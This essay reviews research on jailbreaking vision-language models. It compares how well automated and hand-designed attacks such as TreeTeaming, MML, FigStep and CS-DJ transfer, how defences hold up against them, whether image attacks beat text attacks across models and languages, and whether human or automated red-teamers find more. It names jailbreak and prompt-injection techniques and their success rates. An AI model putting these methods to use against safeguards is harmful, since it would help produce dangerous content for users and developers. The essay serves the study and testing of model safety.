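A hand-designed attack is easy to reuse on a new model. An automated attacker can either reuse its finished test cases on the new model or keep only its strategies and make new test cases from them. Li and colleagues tested both approaches, and the table gives the success rates on GPT-4o.

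| Model the attacks came from | Finished test cases | Strategies |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-VL | 18.8% | 81.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 29.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-4o itself | 87.6% | 87.6% |

Finished test cases developed on two weaker models mostly failed on GPT-4o, but the strategies behind them worked almost as well as strategies developed on GPT-4o itself. Finished test cases developed on GPT-4o succeeded on about 98% of requests with both weaker models.

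The comparison between test cases and strategies isn't quite even. When TreeTeaming reuses a strategy, it writes new test cases and refines them using GPT-4o's answers, whereas finished test cases aren't refined this way. Some of the increase from 18.8% to 81.6% must come from these new attempts, and Li and colleagues don't test the same number of attempts without the old strategies.

Still, searching for strategies on GPT-4o added only about six points over reusing those found on DeepSeek-VL. This suggests that adapting each test case to the target matters more than finding strategies specific to that target. If so, a developer might get much of the benefit of automation by starting with a fixed list of good strategies, including human-designed ones, and letting a model write and revise the test cases.

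Li and colleagues report that GPT-4o's test cases succeed on weaker models, while MML's success rate stays below 2% on both DeepSeek-VL and Qwen2.5-VL. Their main table shows MML at 0% on DeepSeek-VL but at 50.6% on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The contrast therefore holds for the weakest models but is smaller than they suggest.

Ideas from automated attackers can also strengthen hand-designed attacks. Li and colleagues used an idea from TreeTeaming's search to make the images in FigStep and MM-SafetyBench more effective.

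### What happens when the target has a defence?

MML beats TreeTeaming on undefended GPT-4o, with a success rate of 97.8% compared with 87.6%. TreeTeaming does better when the model uses AdaShield, a defence that adds an instruction telling it to check the image for harmful text or objects before answering. With this defence, MML's success rate fell to 53.6% and TreeTeaming's to 75.4%.

Li and colleagues attribute this to the diversity of TreeTeaming's attacks. That is plausible, because AdaShield's instruction looks for the kind of written request that MML hides, and many of TreeTeaming's strategies don't use one. But the reason may simply be that TreeTeaming has several working test cases for a request, all of which AdaShield has to block, while MML has only one. The result therefore doesn't show that a typical TreeTeaming test case is harder to block than a typical MML one.

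Automated attackers aren't always so resistant, since the same defence cut MAMJ's success rate by 29 points.

Another defence, MLLM-Protector, checks answers and rewrites harmful ones. In tests on GPT-4o by Jia and colleagues, it reduced MML's success rate from 56.6% to 0.27%, while AdaShield reduced it only to 37.9%. A filter on answers doesn't have to recognise the attack, so it might work equally well against an automated attacker, but Li and colleagues report results only for AdaShield.

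### The cost of automation

A full TreeTeaming run takes an average of 11.75 hours per target model. Making one test case takes about 78 seconds, and each decision about which strategy to try next takes about 43 seconds. Reusing strategies from an earlier target cuts the total by 42%, to 6.82 hours. The system runs many test cases in parallel, so the total computing time is longer than these run times. Li and colleagues don't report how much a run costs.

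Most hand-designed attacks need far fewer queries. FigStep's images are just rendered text, and a developer can reuse them on any number of models. Running FigStep's 500 test cases five times takes 2,500 queries. TreeTeaming could use up to about 37,500 for the same requests if every strategy used all its attempts.

Because fixed attacks take fewer resources, a developer could run them first, including several versions of MML, and save the automated attacker for the requests where none of them succeeded. The number of new model failures it found would also be a better measure of what automation adds, but none of these comparisons reports that number.

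## Do attacks with images succeed more often than text-only attacks?

Attacks with images do not generally succeed more often than text-only attacks. When people wrote the same attacks with and without images, the text-only versions succeeded slightly more often on average, though results varied a lot between models. Images help much more in some languages and with some kinds of attack.

The answer also depends on which text attack the image attack is compared with. Many papers use the bare harmful request, which is easy to beat. A text attack that uses the same idea as the image attack, or that took as much effort to develop, is harder to beat.

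### The same attacks in two versions

Appen, a data annotation company, ran the best-controlled comparison. For *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2025), 26 experienced red-teamers wrote 726 attacks in 363 pairs. Each pair has an image version and a text-only version that share the same goal and strategy. Annotators rated the answers of four VLMs from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful), without knowing which model had answered or whether the prompt had an image. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), Ford, Van Doren and Dix sent the same prompts to the four models' successors, which brought the total to 82,256 ratings.

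| Model | Text only | With image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 26% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 12% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20% | 19% |
| Pixtral 12B | 63% | 61% |
| Pixtral Large | 60% | 50% |
| Qwen VL Plus | 31% | 47% |
| Qwen Omni | 33% | 35% |
| Overall | 35% | 31% |

The overall difference of four points combines much larger differences in opposite directions. Text attacks had a success rate 21 points higher on GPT-4o, while image attacks were 16 points higher on Qwen VL Plus. With 363 prompts in each version, chance could move a rate by about five points either way, so the one-point differences for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are too small to distinguish from chance.

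The papers describe the success rate as a share of prompts, but the rating counts in the 2025 paper show that it is the share of individual ratings above 1, so even a "mildly harmful" rating counts as a success. The pattern is the same when only ratings of "moderately harmful" or worse are counted. GPT-4o's rate is then 24% for text-only attacks and 6% for attacks with images, while Qwen VL Plus's is 26% for text-only attacks and 36% for attacks with images.

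The 2026 paper contradicts itself about the first four models. Its prose says attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 6.7% of the time with images and 4.3% with text alone, which would reverse the largest gap in the table. It also says text-only attacks succeeded more often on every first-phase model, although Qwen VL Plus is a clear exception. The table is probably right, because the rating counts from 2025 agree with it to within about two percentage points.

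Ford and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that allows for some prompts being more dangerous and some annotators being stricter. For GPT-4o, the reference category, the coefficient for text-only prompts is 2.10, which means the odds of a higher harm rating were about eight times as large (e^2.10) for text as for images. For Qwen VL Plus, the coefficient is 2.10 − 2.85 = −0.75, which means the odds for text were roughly half those for images. Ford and colleagues interpret the 2.10 as showing that text-only prompts drew more harmful answers overall, but it describes only GPT-4o. The fitting procedure didn't fully converge, so these estimates may be off, and the simple rates are safer evidence.

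GPT-4o may have done well on images because it refused them more often. The 2026 paper estimates that it refused outright 83% of the time with images and 40% with text alone. But in the same table, Claude Sonnet 3.5's refusal rate is only about 3%, although the paper describes the Claude models as refusing most often. Some of the rows may be mislabelled, so this explanation is a guess.

### What the pairs do and don't control

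Because the same person created both versions using the same strategy, better writers or easier topics can't have favoured one format. The two versions can still contain different information. In one pair, the image version asks for the home address of a person in a photograph, while the text version names a well-known singer. A model that can't or won't identify a face can't answer the image version. In another pair, the image is a political meme and the text version summarises its argument. Stating the content openly could make a model more likely to refuse, or could make the request easier to understand and answer.

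Most of the image prompts also made little use of the image. Of the 363, 211 (58%) paired a harmless picture with harmful typed text, which models are best at recognising. In one example from the red-teamers' instructions, the typed text is identical in both versions. Another 89 prompts put harmful text in the picture, and 63 paired a harmful picture with harmless text. The rates in the table combine all three types, so the largest group could hide a real advantage for harmful text in pictures.

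This probably explains much of the difference from the earlier experiment, in which models refused less often when part of a request was in an image instead of the typed text.

Each prompt was a single message, and no program searched for the most effective image. During the first phase, the red-teamers could revise a prompt after one of the first four models refused it, but the later four models received the prompts unchanged. The study is therefore good evidence of what people write when asked for an attack in both formats, but weaker evidence of the best attack possible in either.

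### Harmful requests as images in seven languages

In *Beyond Words*, Derner and Batistič (2025) tested a simpler change. They compared each typed harmful request with an image of the same words, shown as a line of black text on a white background and sent with no typed text in the user's message. They drew three samples of 140 requests from a public dataset and machine-translated them from English into six other languages. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was harmful or inappropriate.

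The table shows the average success rate for typed requests, followed by the rate for the same requests as images.

| Language | GPT-4.1-mini | Llama 4 Scout | Qwen2-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1% → 5% | 11% → 4% | 2% → 3% |
| Spanish | 1% → 10% | 2% → 4% | 1% → 2% |
| French | 1% → 13% | 4% → 8% | 1% → 4% |
| German | 2% → 19% | 5% → 5% | 4% → 7% |
| Czech | 1% → 15% | 4% → 19% | 2% → 22% |
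| Slovenian | 2% → 21% | 5% → 22% | 9% → 29% |
| Valencian | 1% → 32% | 3% → 6% | 5% → 16% |

Attacks with images succeeded more often than typed text in 19 of the 21 comparisons. But in English, the average success rate across the three models was slightly lower for images (4.0%) than for typed text (4.7%), because of Llama 4 Scout. In Slovenian, the average was 24% for images and 5.3% for typed text. All of Appen's prompts were in English, so the two studies' results conflict less than their main findings suggest.

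Typed requests succeeded against GPT-4.1-mini only 1% or 2% of the time in each of the seven languages. The languages differed noticeably only when the request was in a picture. The model's safety training on typed text seems to have carried over to Slovenian and Valencian, but much less to pictures of text in those languages. In Valencian, its refusals fell from 83% to 51%.

Poor translations can't easily explain this, because each request had the same translation in both formats. The judge's accuracy is a bigger worry. Derner and Batistič checked some of its decisions by hand and found them accurate overall, but they didn't report accuracy by language.

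Adding a system prompt that told the model to ignore its safeguards helped typed requests, particularly on Llama 4 Scout, where their success rate in English rose from 11% to 21%, compared with 14% for image attacks with the same system prompt. On GPT-4.1-mini, the system prompt often made image attacks less effective. In German, for example, their success rate fell from 19% to 12%.

Success also depends on the topic of the request. *Beyond Text* (Kumar, Jena and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI security company Enkrypt AI, compared typed prompts with versions that put some or all of the words in images. On Llama 4 models, the most effective version succeeded on up to 89% of prompts about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) topics, but on at most 40.8% of prompts about general harms. On GPT-4o and GLM-4.5V, the highest success rates for CBRN prompts were between 17%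 and 24%. The typed prompts were the originals with no jailbreak added, so the results show that the models are vulnerable to image attacks, but not that text attacks would succeed less often.

### An ordinary picture doesn't help

Adding an image can make an attack more likely to succeed, but the effect depends on the image's design. In *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026) tested this with 313 harmful requests. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 1.3% of the requests when they were sent alone and to none when an unrelated harmless image was attached. The rate was 28.4% with images from CS-DJ, which breaks up the request and surrounds the pieces with distracting pictures.

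In the same study, success depended heavily on the attack and the target. Each figure is the share of requests that succeeded, with one attempt per request. VisCo builds a scenario around a generated image. The MML results are for the mirror version of MML.

| Attack | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3-VL-8B | Gemma-3-4B | GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FigStep | 0% | 1% | 13% | 29% | 73% |
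| MML | 81% | 2% | 90% | 96% | 78% |
| CS-DJ | 28% | 32% | 29% | 60% | 84% |
| VisCo | 26% | 3% | 24% | 57% | 67% |

Whether images help depends on which attack and model are tested. On GPT-4o, FigStep succeeds no more often than text-only attacks, but MML succeeds far more often. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, MML barely works, and CS-DJ is the only one of the four attacks with much effect.

The team also tested which features of the images mattered. When they replaced the CS-DJ pictures related to each request with pictures made for other requests, success fell by 12 points on Qwen3-VL-8B but did not change significantly on the other four models. On Gemma-3-4B, success differed by 19 points between images with different padding and borders. That gap is nearly as large as the one between text and image attacks on GPT-4o in Appen's study, so a seemingly minor choice in how the images are drawn could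 change which format succeeds more often.

### The same trick in words and pictures

*Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* gives text a fairer chance, because it compares image attacks with text attacks based on the same ideas. It uses four:

- In the cipher, symbols in a picture stand for the words of the request, and the model receives a key. The text version uses nonsense words instead of symbols.
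- In object replacement, a harmless object takes the place of a harmful one in a scene, and the model has to infer what belongs there.
- In text replacement, harmless words take the place of harmful ones on things like book covers and signs. Object and text replacement share one text version, which puts a harmless word into sentences that originally contained the harmful one.
- In the riddle, the model has to solve analogies to work out the missing parts of the request.

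The table shows the success rate for text, then for images. A request counts as a success if any of up to five attempts works, except that the riddles use combinations of different puzzles.

| Attack | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3-VL-32B | Qwen3-VL-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cipher | 11% / 41% | 89% / 98% | 15% / 15% | 6% / 8% | 85% / 87% | 87% / 86% |
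| Object replacement | 8% / 4% | 59% / 52% | 19% / 46% | 17% / 12% | 39% / 41% | 30% / 36% |
| Text replacement | 8% / 13% | 59% / 33% | 19% / 49% | 17% / 14% | 39% / 58% | 30% / 52% |
| Riddle | 40% / 14% | 68% / 52% | – / 6% | 25% / 13% | 62% / 38% | 52% / 30% |

Before rounding, image attacks succeeded more often than text attacks in 11 of the 23 complete pairs, and text attacks succeeded more often in the other 12. The paper emphasises the cipher attack on Claude Haiku 4.5, where images succeeded almost four times as often as text, but that is the largest gain in the table. On GPT-5.2, images did better only with the cipher, by 2.5 points.

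Riddle attacks always had a higher success rate as text than as images. The models misunderstood the picture riddles more often, so some of the image attacks failed because of weak visual reasoning rather than good safety.

Whether an attack works better as text or as images can differ even between models from the same developer. Text replacement succeeded much more often as text on Gemini 3 Flash, but much more often as images on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Results for a smaller model may therefore not hold for a larger one.

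### Automated attackers with and without images

The most direct test is to run the same automated attacker on the same requests with and without images. Wang, Sycara and Xie (2026) did this in *Jailbreaking Frontier Foundation Models Through Intention Deception* with their own conversational attacker, iDecep, and an earlier one, Chain-of-Attack. They paired each of 100 harmful tasks with a harmless image from the internet and used Qwen-Plus as the attacker model for both methods.

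| Target | iDecep, text | iDecep, with images | Chain-of-Attack, text | Chain-of-Attack, with images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96% | 97% | 34% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 98% | 44% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59% | 65% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 63% | 84% | 2% | 0% |

Images clearly raised the success rate only for iDecep on GPT-5. On GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, iDecep already succeeded almost every time with text alone, so images could hardly improve it. Chain-of-Attack's text-only success rate was low enough to improve, but adding images didn't raise it. Harmless images therefore seem to help only an attacker that can make use of them.

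The gain on GPT-5 may also be smaller than it looks. When GPT-3.5 Turbo was the attacker model, iDecep reached 79% on GPT-5 with text alone, five percentage points below its best result with images. Changing the attacker model had almost as much effect as adding images. The success rates also include cases in which the target declined the request but gave harmful information in its alternative answer. These cases make up 61 of the 84 percentage points for GPT-5 with images, so stricter judging might produce a different gap.

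IDEATOR gained only modestly from combining images and text. In *Contextual Image Attack* (2025), removing the image greatly reduced success on GPT-4o, and tests on Gemini 2.0 Flash showed the same trend. But that attack was designed around its image, so these results show that the attack needs the image. They don't show that an attack designed for text from the start would do worse. In the OpenRT tests, the most successful attack on VLMs used no images.

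Attackers may sometimes gain more from moving words into an image than from adding visual content that isn't text. *Text is All You Need for Vision-Language Model Jailbreaking* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adapted CS-DJ by replacing its distracting photographs with pictures of unrelated written questions. This version succeeded on 53% of 750 requests with Qwen3-VL-8B, compared with 39% for CS-DJ. On the larger Qwen3-VL-30B, the two were almost level, at 58% and 56%.

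### Older and newer models

Early tests suggested that image attacks succeeded less often than text attacks. In *Red Teaming GPT-4V*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2024) tried 29 text methods and three image methods on 11 models, using 1,445 harmful questions. No image method succeeded on more than 0.07% of the questions with GPT-4V. The best computed text attack also rarely succeeded, reaching 2.39% on GPT-4.

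Text and image attacks differed more in how well they transferred between open models. Text jailbreaks that AutoDAN evolved on Llama 2 raised the success rate on Vicuna-7B from 11% to 54%. Two methods that used MiniGPT-4 to compute adversarial image perturbations raised the success rate on that model from about 10% to between 34% and 37%. On the other four open VLMs, the same images added less than three percentage points, and on two of them they lowered the success rate.

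This conclusion was fair for perturbations in 2024, but not for images in general. Both perturbation methods left the harmful question in the typed prompt, where GPT-4V could refuse it. FigStep, the third image method, needs no computation on another model, and it succeeded more often than the typed question alone on all five open VLMs.

In Appen's data, the gap between text and image success rates shrank in three of the four model families. From GPT-4o to GPT-5, the success rate rose from 9% to 27% with images and fell from 30% to 26% with text. The gap also nearly disappeared for Claude, where both rates rose but the image rate rose more, and for Qwen, where the image rate fell. For Pixtral, text's lead over images grew from two points to ten. These are ordinary attacks written by people, so GPT-5's similar rates don't mean that it resists specialised image attacks as well as text ones.

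### When to expect an advantage from images

Images are most likely to help an attack when they replace the harmful words in the typed prompt and the target model can still work out the meaning. The advantage should be larger in languages where the model's safety training covers images poorly. It should be small when the image only accompanies an openly harmful typed request, or when a puzzle is harder to understand as a picture. Because the exceptions are specific to each model, a developer with a limited budget would do better to try a few attacks of each kind on the actual target than to rely on an average from other models.

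Some requests, such as those MM-Plan was built for, have no text-only version to compare with. A developer has to test those with images, even if text attacks succeed more often on everything else.

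## Do automated attackers find more than human red-teamers?

No published study seems to have given people and an automated attacker the same VLM, harmful requests and number of attempts. Ford and colleagues had experienced red-teamers write attacks on VLMs, but didn't run an automated attacker. The closest experiment tests a different kind of attack, and the larger comparisons use only text. In the text comparisons, automated attackers did better than most individual people, but one automated search did worse than a large group.

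### People attacking with images

Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran a public competition, the Visual Vulnerabilities Challenge, from 19 March to 20 April 2025. Participants competed for $60,000 in prizes by attacking six VLMs. Every Wednesday, Gray Swan released new harmful goals that depended on an image, such as getting the model to work out a street address from a photograph of a skyline. AI and human judges scored each submission on how harmful the answer was, how much the attack relied on the image and how original the attack was.

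*Picture Perfect Jailbreaks* (Croft) reports 14,448 confirmed jailbreaks in 193,309 conversational turns, a rate of 7.5%. The rate ranged from about 5.2% for the most resistant model to 9.4% for the least resistant. Participants submitted only 41,233 attempts for judging, so the success rate per submission was 35%. Neither the 7.5% nor the 35% is comparable with a success rate per harmful request. Croft doesn't name the models or give the number of participants.

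The number of jailbreaks also overstates how many different weaknesses people found. The winner, Jay Rana, used a single role-play template for every goal, changing only the image and a line or two of text. Other participants reused a few scripts with new pictures. People who are paid for successes can evidently settle on one trick, as an automated attacker can when it is rewarded only for harmful answers.

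*Pushing the Limits of Safety* (2025) describes another competition, in which 86 teams attacked VLMs with images and text, first in a white-box phase and then in a black-box phase. Like Gray Swan's, it shows that people can find many failures with images, but it wasn't designed to compare people with an automated attacker.

### The closest comparison on VLMs

In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) had people and automated attackers try to hijack some of the same VLMs with prompt injections. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in something the model reads while doing a task, such as an email or a web page. The aim is to make the model follow the hidden instruction as well as, or instead of, the user's request.

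The team was testing a defence that turns untrusted text into a picture of black text on a white background before the model reads it, so each attack had a text version and an image version. The injections were usually less effective as images, whereas jailbreaks often become more effective. Zhang and colleagues suggest this happens because developers train models to obey instructions mostly in typed text, so models are less likely to obey an instruction in a picture even when they can read it.

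Seven expert red-teamers spent 144 hours on the attacks, at a cost of about $20,000. They could read the model's answers and the actions it took, then revise their attacks. Of the 2,894 attacks they submitted, 386 worked on at least one model as text or as an image. The study also included two automated attackers. One used reinforcement learning to write a short addition to a fixed template, and the other used an AI agent to write and revise whole templates.

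The table shows how many of 42 simulated banking tasks each group of attacks compromised. A task counts under "Pooled" if any human or automated attack worked on it.

| Target | Text, people | Text, pooled | Image, people | Image, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41 | 41 | 3 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 20 | 35 | 9 | 13 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 |

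These counts come from the paper's percentages. The pooled and human results for these four models are probably comparable, although Zhang and colleagues write that the pooled results cover 45 tasks and shouldn't be compared directly with the human ones. The pooled percentages for these models correspond to whole numbers of tasks only if there were 42 tasks.

If so, automation added 15 tasks to what people had found on GPT-5.4 mini with text, and four with images. It added almost nothing on the other three models. However, the human experts worked directly on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, while the automated attackers never practised on either, so all the automated attacks in the pool were developed on other models.

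The pooled results show what automation added to the human attacks, but not the reverse. Zhang and colleagues report separate results for the automated attackers, but those also cover office tasks and count attempts differently. For example, the reinforcement-learning attacker succeeded on only 5.6% of its tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5 using text, while people compromised 41 of 42. However, the automated attacker could add at most 30 tokens to a template, whereas people could rewrite the whole attack.

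In this experiment, both the human red-teamers and the automated attackers wrote only text, which a program turned into plain images. The experiment therefore can't show whether people are better than automated attackers at choosing a photograph, drawing a diagram or splitting a request between picture and prompt.

### A crowd against one automated search

The text-only study that most directly compares human and automated attackers also concerns prompt injection. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences, most of which had looked strong in their developers' own evaluations. They adapted their attacks to each defence and broke most of the defences more than 90% of the time. In one part of the study, they held an online competition with more than 500 participants and compared the results with those of an automated search.

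The search runs the usual attack loop, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the attacker model. People and the search attempted the same 29 scenarios, each combining a task, a target model and in most cases a defence. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% of them with up to 800 queries per scenario.

This compares a crowd with a single automated run. If each of 100 people independently had a 5% chance of success, at least one would succeed 99.4% of the time. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. A developer choosing between one red-teamer and one search would therefore have little reason to expect the person to do better, unless that person was unusually good.

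Nasr and colleagues think the search would do much better with several independent runs, because its results varied a lot from run to run. It also usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries. IDEATOR showed a similar pattern on images, where starting fresh helped more than revising further. A fairer comparison would give the search as many separate starts as there were human red-teamers.

Human effort also varied, since participants could choose which scenarios to work on. The competition paid them extra for the shortest successful attack, while the automated search was not rewarded for brevity. Most human submissions failed, and on several challenges with GPT-5 Mini fewer than 1% succeeded, so the crowd's perfect record partly reflects the number of people trying.

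The search tried many approaches without being told to, including different languages, encodings and document formats, but Nasr and colleagues didn't notice a completely new strategy among its attacks. They describe this as an impression rather than a measurement, and they don't apply the same test to the human attacks. Newer attacker models may also be more inventive than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### People with and without scripts

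A much larger study, *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, seems to reach the opposite conclusion. Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 text-based security challenges hosted on Crucible, a public platform from the security company Dreadnode. In a typical challenge, the user tries to get a language model to reveal a secret it has been told to protect.

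The study counted each user's work on each challenge as one case. Users solved the challenge in 69.5% of the cases where they automated at least some of their attempts, compared with 47.6% of the cases where they worked entirely by hand. But users chose whether to automate, so the difference may partly reflect their skill and persistence.

Differences in challenge difficulty don't seem to explain the gap. Mulla and colleagues point out that users are more likely to automate difficult challenges, because easy ones don't need a script. But based on the published rates for each challenge, manual users would have solved about 48% of challenges if they had attempted the same mix as users who automated, which is almost the same as their actual rate.

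Persistence is harder to rule out as an explanation. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts, compared with eight for manual sessions. On one challenge, an automated session failed 613 times before it succeeded. People willing to write a script may also be more skilled and more determined to finish.

The way the researchers identified automation makes this worse. They had no direct record of who used a script, so they inferred it from behaviour. They first labelled sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual, then used a trained classifier and two language models to help with the less obvious cases. Someone who gave up after five messages would therefore normally count as manual, even if they would have used a script next, and this lowers the manual success rate.

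In 187 of the automated group's 347 user-challenge pairs, users did part of the work by hand. These hybrid pairs succeeded 63.1% of the time, compared with 76.9% for pairs that used only automation. Mulla and colleagues recommend combining manual and automated methods, but these figures don't show that the combination works better. The hybrids may have done worse because many users turned to a script only after failing by hand, or because they were working on harder challenges.

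When manual users succeeded, they were usually faster, taking a median of 1.5 minutes compared with 11.6 for automated users. This difference too is partly a selection effect, because people don't write scripts for challenges they can solve in two minutes.

In this study, "automated" mostly means that a person designed an attack and used a program to send many versions of it, not that an AI attacker replaced the person. The results are good evidence that tools help people make more attempts, and that making more attempts helps them solve more challenges. They are much weaker evidence about whether a system such as TreeTeaming would outperform a skilled red-teamer.

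### Why text results may not carry over to images

Images could favor either human or automated attackers. A person can take a photograph, or notice something unusual in one, without having to describe it to an image generator. But making and editing pictures by hand is slow. A program can produce hundreds of versions with different layouts, and small changes in layout can greatly affect whether an attack succeeds.

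The goals also differ in how easily success can be checked. A program can check whether an attacker obtained the secret on Crucible, and it can usually check whether the model took the forbidden action in the prompt-injection tests. Deciding whether an answer to a question about an image is harmful often requires judging the context. An automated attacker learns from its judge, so an unreliable judge affects its search as well as its final score. A human red-teamer can notice that the judge has missed something and carry on.

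### How instructions change what an attacker finds

Even when an automated attacker runs alone, someone has to tell it what to look for. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, studied how much those instructions matter. They reviewed 38 manual red-teaming exercises and 190 automated methods, then ran an experiment that varied only the instructions.

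Their review found that people and AI agents get quite different instructions:

| | Instructions for people | Instructions for AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | States the goal of the exercise | Assigns a role, such as an expert red-teamer |
| Subject | Often a specific area that suits the person's expertise | Usually harm in general |
| Limits | Often describes actions to avoid | Often tells the agent to ignore ethical and legal limits |
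| Task | May include both attacking and judging | Usually one or the other |
| Feedback | A judgment after the attack | Often a score after each attempt |
| Resources | From 30 minutes to two weeks | A number of queries or rounds |

Some of these differences are practical, since people need to know what they are allowed to do and an AI attacker may refuse to help unless its instructions discourage refusal. But the differences also mean that human testers and an automated attacker can look for different things even when they have the same target. If the people find more medical failures, for instance, that may simply be because someone asked them to look for those.

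Feffer and colleagues started with five sets of instructions from real exercises, including ones by Anthropic, Meta and Gray Swan. They had a language model rewrite each set for three kinds of harm (physical, psychological and harm to a person's autonomy) at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. For each version, an AI attacker wrote 100 prompts and refined them with PAIR against five text models, for a planned total of 22,500 attacks. After removing failed runs, they had 20,812 results, which a single AI judge scored.

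All five original sets of instructions were written for people. Feffer and colleagues chose them because instructions for agents depend so closely on the surrounding software that it is hard to change one feature at a time. The experiment therefore shows how an AI attacker responds to instructions meant for people, but it can't show whether people would respond the same way, because none took part.

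The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded:

| Feature of the instructions | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Examples of what to look for | 21.7% with examples, 14.4% without |
| Explicit definitions of harm | 15.1% with definitions, 18.7% without |
| Length | 18.0% for short, 14.9% for medium, 19.2% for long |
| Precision about the harm | 18.3% for a broad area, 16.1% for a narrower one, 17.3% for a specific harm |

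Short instructions did better than long ones after the team adjusted for the other factors, so the small lead for long instructions in the table isn't good evidence that they work better. Medium-length instructions did worst with or without the adjustment. Feffer and colleagues suggest that short instructions let the attacker use its existing knowledge, long ones give it useful context, and medium ones restrict it without helping enough. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it.

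For physical harm and harm to autonomy, attacks succeeded less often as the instructions became more precise. For psychological harm, they succeeded most often when the instructions named one specific harm. On GLM-5.2, the largest target, the success rate for physical harm fell from 13.9% with a broad description to 5.3% with a specific one. The specific request was for something that most developers train their models to refuse. With the broad description, the attacker may have found more failures because it asked for less dangerous things. A higher success rate therefore doesn't always mean that the instructions are better for safety testing.

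The results for examples and definitions are the weakest because Feffer and colleagues didn't add or remove these features themselves. Two of the five original sets contained examples and two contained definitions, so the comparison could reflect other differences between the sets. The results for precision are stronger because the team varied it deliberately. They also reproduced the main findings with a commercial frontier model, as attacker and as target.

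Instructions had a modest effect overall. The four features in the table explained about 6% of the variation in whether an attack succeeded. Adding the type of harm, the original set of instructions and the target model raised that to about 10%. The rest must come from something else, such as the exact prompt.

Still, Feffer and colleagues argue convincingly that an attacker is less likely to find a kind of harm its instructions never mention, so the absence of that harm from the results is poor evidence that the model is safe. They argue that people still shape automated red-teaming through the instructions they write, and recommend that researchers publish those instructions, or at least describe them.

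### What people and automation each do well

The clearest advantage of automated attackers is that they can keep trying, as the Crucible data directly show. An attacker such as TreeTeaming can also complete a full run on a new target in about 12 hours, with no need to recruit people or run a competition, so it is practical to repeat the test whenever the model changes.

People can also produce large numbers of attacks if someone pays for them. In another competition, run with the UK AI Security Institute, participants made 1.8 million attempts on 22 AI models in a month, and about 62,000 succeeded (Gray Swan, 2025). Scale alone therefore doesn't distinguish automated attacks from human ones, though a program makes it easier to repeat attacks under the same conditions.

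The case for people is strongest for deciding what to test. In the Visual Vulnerabilities Challenge, Gray Swan's staff chose the new goals each week. One team member pushed to include working out locations from photographs because the models were so good at it. Automated attackers can generate topics, but they usually start from a list of harms that people wrote. No study here tests whether an automated attacker could have come up with Gray Swan's goals by itself.

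People may also have knowledge that an attacker model lacks. In Feffer and colleagues' review, one exercise from the Korean university KAIST recruited people with experience of harmful stereotypes to look for them. Other exercises used doctors or security professionals. This is a sensible way to find problems that outsiders might miss, but these examples show how developers use expertise and don't measure how much it helps.

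There is better evidence that people are needed to judge difficult cases. Gray Swan's reviewers spent more time on optical illusions than on any other category, because they had to decide whether a wrong answer was a safety failure or just a mistake about geometry. In Nasr and colleagues' competition, automatic scoring sometimes failed, and human judges settled appeals.

Feffer and colleagues had to read descriptions of murder, abuse and self-harm to check their automated results. Replacing human attackers with a program doesn't spare the people who review what it finds, and may give them more to read. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) compares red-teaming with content moderation, where companies have also tried to automate distressing work. It argues that automation should support human judgment rather than replace it, and that developers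 should protect reviewers' skills and well-being.

### How a developer can combine them

Meta uses both manual and automated red-teaming. Mehrabi and colleagues write that manual red-teaming gives them confidence that they have covered "vast and emergent topics", while automation lets them extend the findings to a larger scale. They don't provide data on how well manual red-teaming covers those topics, but FERRET's design shows how the two methods can be combined.

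People supply descriptions of forbidden behaviour, starting strategies and a few examples for each. The attacker and an automated judge then run the conversations, and human annotators check a sample. If people find a new kind of failure, the developer can add it to the examples and have the attacker look for variations.

This arrangement is useful even if automated attackers invent attacks as well as people do, because a developer still has to decide which behaviours are unacceptable and whether the judge is applying that decision correctly. It also makes sense to have some people attack the model without using the automated system's categories, because people limited to those categories may only find more examples of problems the developer already knows about.

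Developers still seem to want outside red-teamers. In October 2026, Gray Swan's *Latest News* announced a $300,000 challenge with leading AI labs to recruit new red-teamers, including people without a technical background.
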